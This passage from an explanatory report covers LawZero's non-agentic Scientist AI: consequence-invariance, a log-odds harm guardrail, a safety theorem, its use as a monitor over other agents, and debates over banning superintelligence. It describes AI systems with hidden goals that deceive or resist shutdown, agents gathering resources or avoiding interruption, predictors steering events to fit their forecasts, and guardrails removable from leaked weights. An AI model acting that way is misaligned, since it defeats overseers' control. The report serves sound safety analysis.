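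For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor rates each one. Whenever someone in the data asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible reasons for the assertion. This would train the predictor to judge truth in fields where the data contain few recorded facts.

A predictor can also become more accurate by changing the world to fit its forecasts. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. To avoid this, the developers would train the predictor only on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. They also could not choose between two versions by comparing their performance in use. LawZero calls this consequence-invariance. The predictor could still forecast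 the effects of its own answers if asked, but nothing in its training would favour one effect over another.

The technical paper illustrates the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, where the published forecast affects the odds of each direction. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, so it cannot steer the marker from both sides towards a chosen point right of the middle. It could still hold the marker in the middle, because the middle is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how symmetrical the possible outcomes are, a question the researchers leave for later.

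### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, ordinary computer code around the predictor would ask it for the probability of some harm, which the designers have defined, if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The code compares the two as log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). It withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

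where α is a threshold that the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the recipe a 55 per cent chance of working and puts the chance of serious harm from saying so at 30 per cent. The other probabilities in the table, and a threshold of 0.5, are invented.

| Answer | Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Result |
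|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the toxin recipe works | 1 per cent | 30 per cent | 3.7 | Withheld |
| A routine chemistry fact | 1 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 0.2 | Released |
| Advice that makes a very rare harm less rare | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | Withheld |

In the last row, this measure leads the code to treat the advice as worse than the toxin recipe, although the advice is 3,000 times less likely to cause harm. Designers can limit this problem by treating all probabilities below a floor as equal, but they then miss small risks of very large disasters.

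The same calculation could check an agent built by another company. The agent would propose an action, the predictor would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and the code would block the action if that chance was too high. Bengio and colleagues list this as one of three uses, alongside helping human scientists and helping to build more capable AI safely.

Scientist AI would not be a substitute if used as a guardrail, because the dangerous agent would still exist. The guardrail would make the agent less harmful, as the ventilation hood did for the phosphorus vat. Bengio and colleagues present this use as a way to manage risk if society builds powerful agents anyway, but it is the subject of much of the project's publicity. A news report on the project's funding describes the system as "an AI babysitter for other AIs".

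### What the safety argument proves

On 2 July 2026 LawZero announced a mathematical safety argument for the predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the defined harm by more than a set amount.

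They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are, on average, from the ideal Bayesian ones. Within a band, predictors are about equally wrong, but wrong about different things. The theorem is

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies the share by at most a million, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a trillion, the limit would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

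Before training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most R. Training multiplies that share by at most C, so afterwards it is at most C × R, and averaging over the bands cannot raise this limit. The researchers say the theorem is simple algebra once one accepts the limit on C. The main argument is over whether C and R are small.

The researchers think R is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. For example, an AI guardrail on a mental-health chatbot might have to wrongly approve 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users. If 1 in 100 predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and it probably greatly understates the danger because errors can share a cause. A predictor that underestimated one kind of emotional harm, for instance,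 would make most of the 10,000 errors together.

They think C is small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects, so any drift towards dangerous predictors would be a coincidence. This is a better argument, but it is not a measurement, and nobody can calculate C or R directly. The paper suggests training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones, which could show that R is too large but could not prove that it is small.

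The argument also depends on conditions outside the theorem. The training data must not come from someone trying to steer the result. With enough computing power, the predictor must approach the ideal answers and use language as people mean it. The ideal predictor, with the guardrail, must also be safe over a long series of answers, although many individually acceptable answers could together cause harm. The researchers measure harm by what the ideal predictor would expect from the data, so a hazard that the data do not reveal would go unnoticed.

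A system's answers might also not reflect what it has learned internally. Requiring the Explainer to give its reasons helps, because reasons that do not support the conclusion make the predictor's probabilities inconsistent, and training penalises such inconsistency. The researchers admit that this would miss anything the system cannot put into words.

The guarantees do not cover several dangers, including deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, and larger systems built around the predictor. The abstract states that they do not prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the organisation is now working on such agentic extensions.

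### What exists so far

LawZero has a design and a proof but has not published a working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper sets out what the software that rewrites the training data must achieve but does not provide it. It also says that developers should not start the predictor from an existing language model, so LawZero could not simply adapt another company's model. In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and testing what LawZero (2026) called core components of the system.

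LawZero has raised money faster than it has produced results. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, hosted the project at first, and LawZero became a separate corporation in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). It reportedly raised an initial US$30 million from donors and then won a grant from the Gates Foundation (The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany together committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026).

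*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada, run with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. When governments replaced CFCs, they paid developing countries to switch, but chemical companies developed most of the new refrigerants because they expected to sell them. LawZero has no such market yet, so governments and donors are paying to develop the replacement.

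### Bounded services and tool AI

Other researchers have proposed ways to get the benefits of superintelligence without building a single powerful agent. The engineer Eric Drexler described one, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He observed that AI is developed as products that each do a job, such as translating a document, and he expected software to take over more and more of the work of developing new ones. Together, these services could eventually do everything people can do, including creating further services, without any single system needing lasting goals of its own.

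Each service would get a limited task, budget and amount of time. To design a factory, one service might propose plans, others might look for faults and estimate costs, and people would choose a plan. Drexler accepted that some services would act as agents within their tasks. He argued that buyers would have no compelling reason to want a general agent as well, and that developers could prevent collusion by making services different from one another and having them check each other's work. He did not claim that a world with such services would be safe from people who used them to do harm.

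Companies have since moved partly in the direction Drexler expected. They sell agents that work on one assignment at a time, often with a spending limit, but the same general model usually does the programming, the research and the checking. Copies of one model check each other less reliably than different systems would, because the copies are likely to miss the same things.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, starts from what the law should forbid. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A system with one or two of these can be a useful tool. A program that predicts protein shapes is very capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but does little besides drive. He calls systems that people can control "tool AI" and would keep developing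 them.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025, Chapter 8) proposes limits on computing power to keep anyone from building AI with all three properties, backed by licensing and by strict legal liability for developers who combine them. It suggests capping training at 10^27 operations and running a model at 10^20 operations a second. The training cap is a thousand times the one in the MAGIC proposal for a single international AI developer.

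| | Scientist AI | Comprehensive AI Services | Tool AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it leaves out | Goals | A single general agent | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence |
| Can it act in the world? | Only through separate code that people can inspect | Yes, on limited tasks | Yes, if it is narrow or not very capable |
| What stops others from building a powerful agent? | Nothing in the design | Lack of demand, if Drexler is right | Law |

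Only Aguirre's plan includes a ban, but Bengio separately signed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

### Agents outperform tools

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known objection in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read and act on it, so a competitor who lets the system act will be faster and cheaper. Gwern also argued that agents learn better, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem will become more intelligent than one that passively receives data. If that is right, a developer who removes agency loses some of the intelligence too.

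Bengio and colleagues partly explain how non-agentic AI could help researchers learn from experiments. A researcher can use a predictor to estimate how likely each possible result of an experiment is, and how far each result would change the odds between rival theories. Ordinary code can then pick the experiment that should be most informative. The predictor needs no goals because the code follows a rule that people wrote and can read.

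But the code has to search an enormous number of possible experiments, and much of a scientist's skill lies in deciding which ones are worth considering. The Explainer would help by proposing ideas. Nobody has yet shown that a predictor combined with such code can match an agent that learned to do research by trial and error.

Events have largely supported Gwern on the commercial question. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues themselves wrote that the leading companies were concentrating on agents. Anthropic's Mythos models are dangerous partly because they can work without human help, but customers who defend software also want models that can find and fix faults on their own. LawZero may be right that its design has "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but a company that wants the work done will still prefer an agent to a very accurate adviser.

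Bengio replies that competition between companies should not decide whether agents are built. In 2025 he and his colleagues compared the race to build them to a game that every player can lose, and called global coordination the only solution. Governments might be more willing to agree on limits if a safer kind of AI offered many of the same benefits. DuPont's list of promising CFC substitutes helped the ozone treaty in this way, before most of them were ready to sell. But governments already knew what those compounds would be used for, and a non-agentic predictor can do only part of what an agent does.

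### From predictor to agent

Anyone with free access to a strong predictor could turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a loop in which the user asks what to do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. A short program can run this loop without the user, and the predictor and program together are then an agent. In 2023 hobbyists did much the same with language models, using Auto-GPT, a program that fed a model's output back to it as instructions.

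Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops, and agents became reliable enough to sell only after companies trained models specifically to act. So converting a predictor into an agent with little effort does not necessarily produce a good agent. But these failures came partly from the models, which lost track of long tasks and mispredicted the effects of their actions. A much better predictor would make fewer of these mistakes.

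Unlike the agents that companies now build, such an agent would have a goal that a person chose and wrote in code others can read, so there would be less risk of a hidden goal that emerged in training. This would make accidents less likely but would not stop a malicious user. Accidents could still happen, because a harmless-looking goal could lead the agent to gather resources or avoid interruption when the predictor correctly predicts that these steps make success more likely.

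The main defence is the guardrail, which could refuse to answer when the answer would serve a dangerous plan. Users could not remove it while the predictor stayed on LawZero's servers, but it is separate from the predictor, so anyone who obtained the parameters could run the predictor without it. A language model that refuses dangerous requests has the refusals built in, although people can often remove them easily. LawZero would therefore have to guard its parameters as closely as Anthropic guards those of Mythos, and could not safely release an open-weight version.

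### What buyers and governments want

Whether Scientist AI is a substitute depends on the user, as it did with the crush-resistant OxyContin tablet. A cancer researcher who wants better hypotheses would lose little by switching to it, and might benefit from its honest probabilities. An insurer that wants forecasts would lose nothing. A software company that wants programs written and installed overnight would lose most of what it pays for, and a business that hopes to replace its staff would lose nearly everything.

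Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a net present value of about 10 quadrillion dollars. The figure is little more than a guess. But much of the value would come from AI that replaces staff by doing their work without supervision, so a system that just answers questions could provide only part of it.

Governments also want an advantage over their rivals. Bengio and colleagues expect states to build military AI for that reason and compare the race with the Cuban missile crisis, when both sides risked a nuclear war that neither could have won. An army whose AI only gave advice would fear an opponent whose AI acted immediately. Armies would probably accept a predictor alongside their agents but not in place of them.

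Canada and Germany have a reason to support LawZero. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the project as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", meaning AI that does not depend on foreign companies. Neither country has a company that leads the race to superintelligence, so they give up less by backing a different kind of AI than the United States or China would. Their support shows that some governments will fund the substitute, but not that the United States or China would accept it.

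Hidden goals are also a problem for buyers, since companies and militaries do not want agents that deceive them or resist shutdown. If agents become visibly unreliable, a trustworthy predictor becomes more attractive, first as a guardrail and perhaps later as a replacement. This shift depends largely on whether the warning signs come early and are hard to ignore.

### The case for a ban

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal and now runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls on governments to forbid superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The argument is strongest if control, once lost, cannot be regained. CFCs had been in use for decades when chemists found that they damaged the ozone layer, and there was still time to stop. A government that waited for similar evidence about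 superintelligence might be unable to act on it.

Campaigners also argue that companies will not stop themselves. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites two pieces of news from August. OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest risk rating in its own safety rules. Soon afterwards, the Financial Times reported that the company had dismantled the team that makes those assessments. Other staff may have taken over the work, but the report shows that a company can change its safety arrangements whenever it likes.

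Scientist AI does not resolve these campaigners' worries, because it does not exist yet and others would keep building agents in the meantime. But it could make a ban easier to defend, because the ban's supporters could offer people something to replace what they would lose.

By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, and Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, had proposed one in Britain (Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's ban, but the government replied that the ban was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*,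 welcomed the calls but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

### Why neither a ban nor a required design may work

Opponents of a ban doubt that anyone can define what it would forbid. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits that the bill would outlaw. The sponsors could narrow the definition to systems far beyond today's, but then nobody may know that a developer has broken the law until the system exists. A ban defined by ability alone could also forbid a superintelligent predictor, the substitute that Bengio wants to build.

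Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) argues for regulation and better security instead of a ban. This would let useful development continue, and it would not leave law-abiding countries behind, as a ban could if others ignored it. The approach suits dangers such as hacking, where defenders can repair the damage and learn from it. It does much less to address Miotti's main worry, an AI system that people can no longer control.

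Governments could instead require a safer design and let companies compete within it. Congress did this with car pollution in 1970, and officials could check the result by measuring the exhaust. Checking a predictor for hidden goals would be harder. Bengio and colleagues concede that their condition on training is hard to test or certify from a system's answers. An inspector would need to see the training data, the reward signals and how the company chose between versions, and would have to trust that the company had not trained another model elsewhere.

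A limit on computing power is easier to enforce, because the largest training runs need big data centres that are hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a fixed limit would weaken each year. It could also hold back the substitute, Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues expect to become safer and more accurate with more computing power. They say that coming close to the ideal answers may take a great deal of it. A legislator who wanted both the limit and the substitute would have to exempt Scientist AI, and someone would then have to verify that systems presented as Scientist AI really had no goals.
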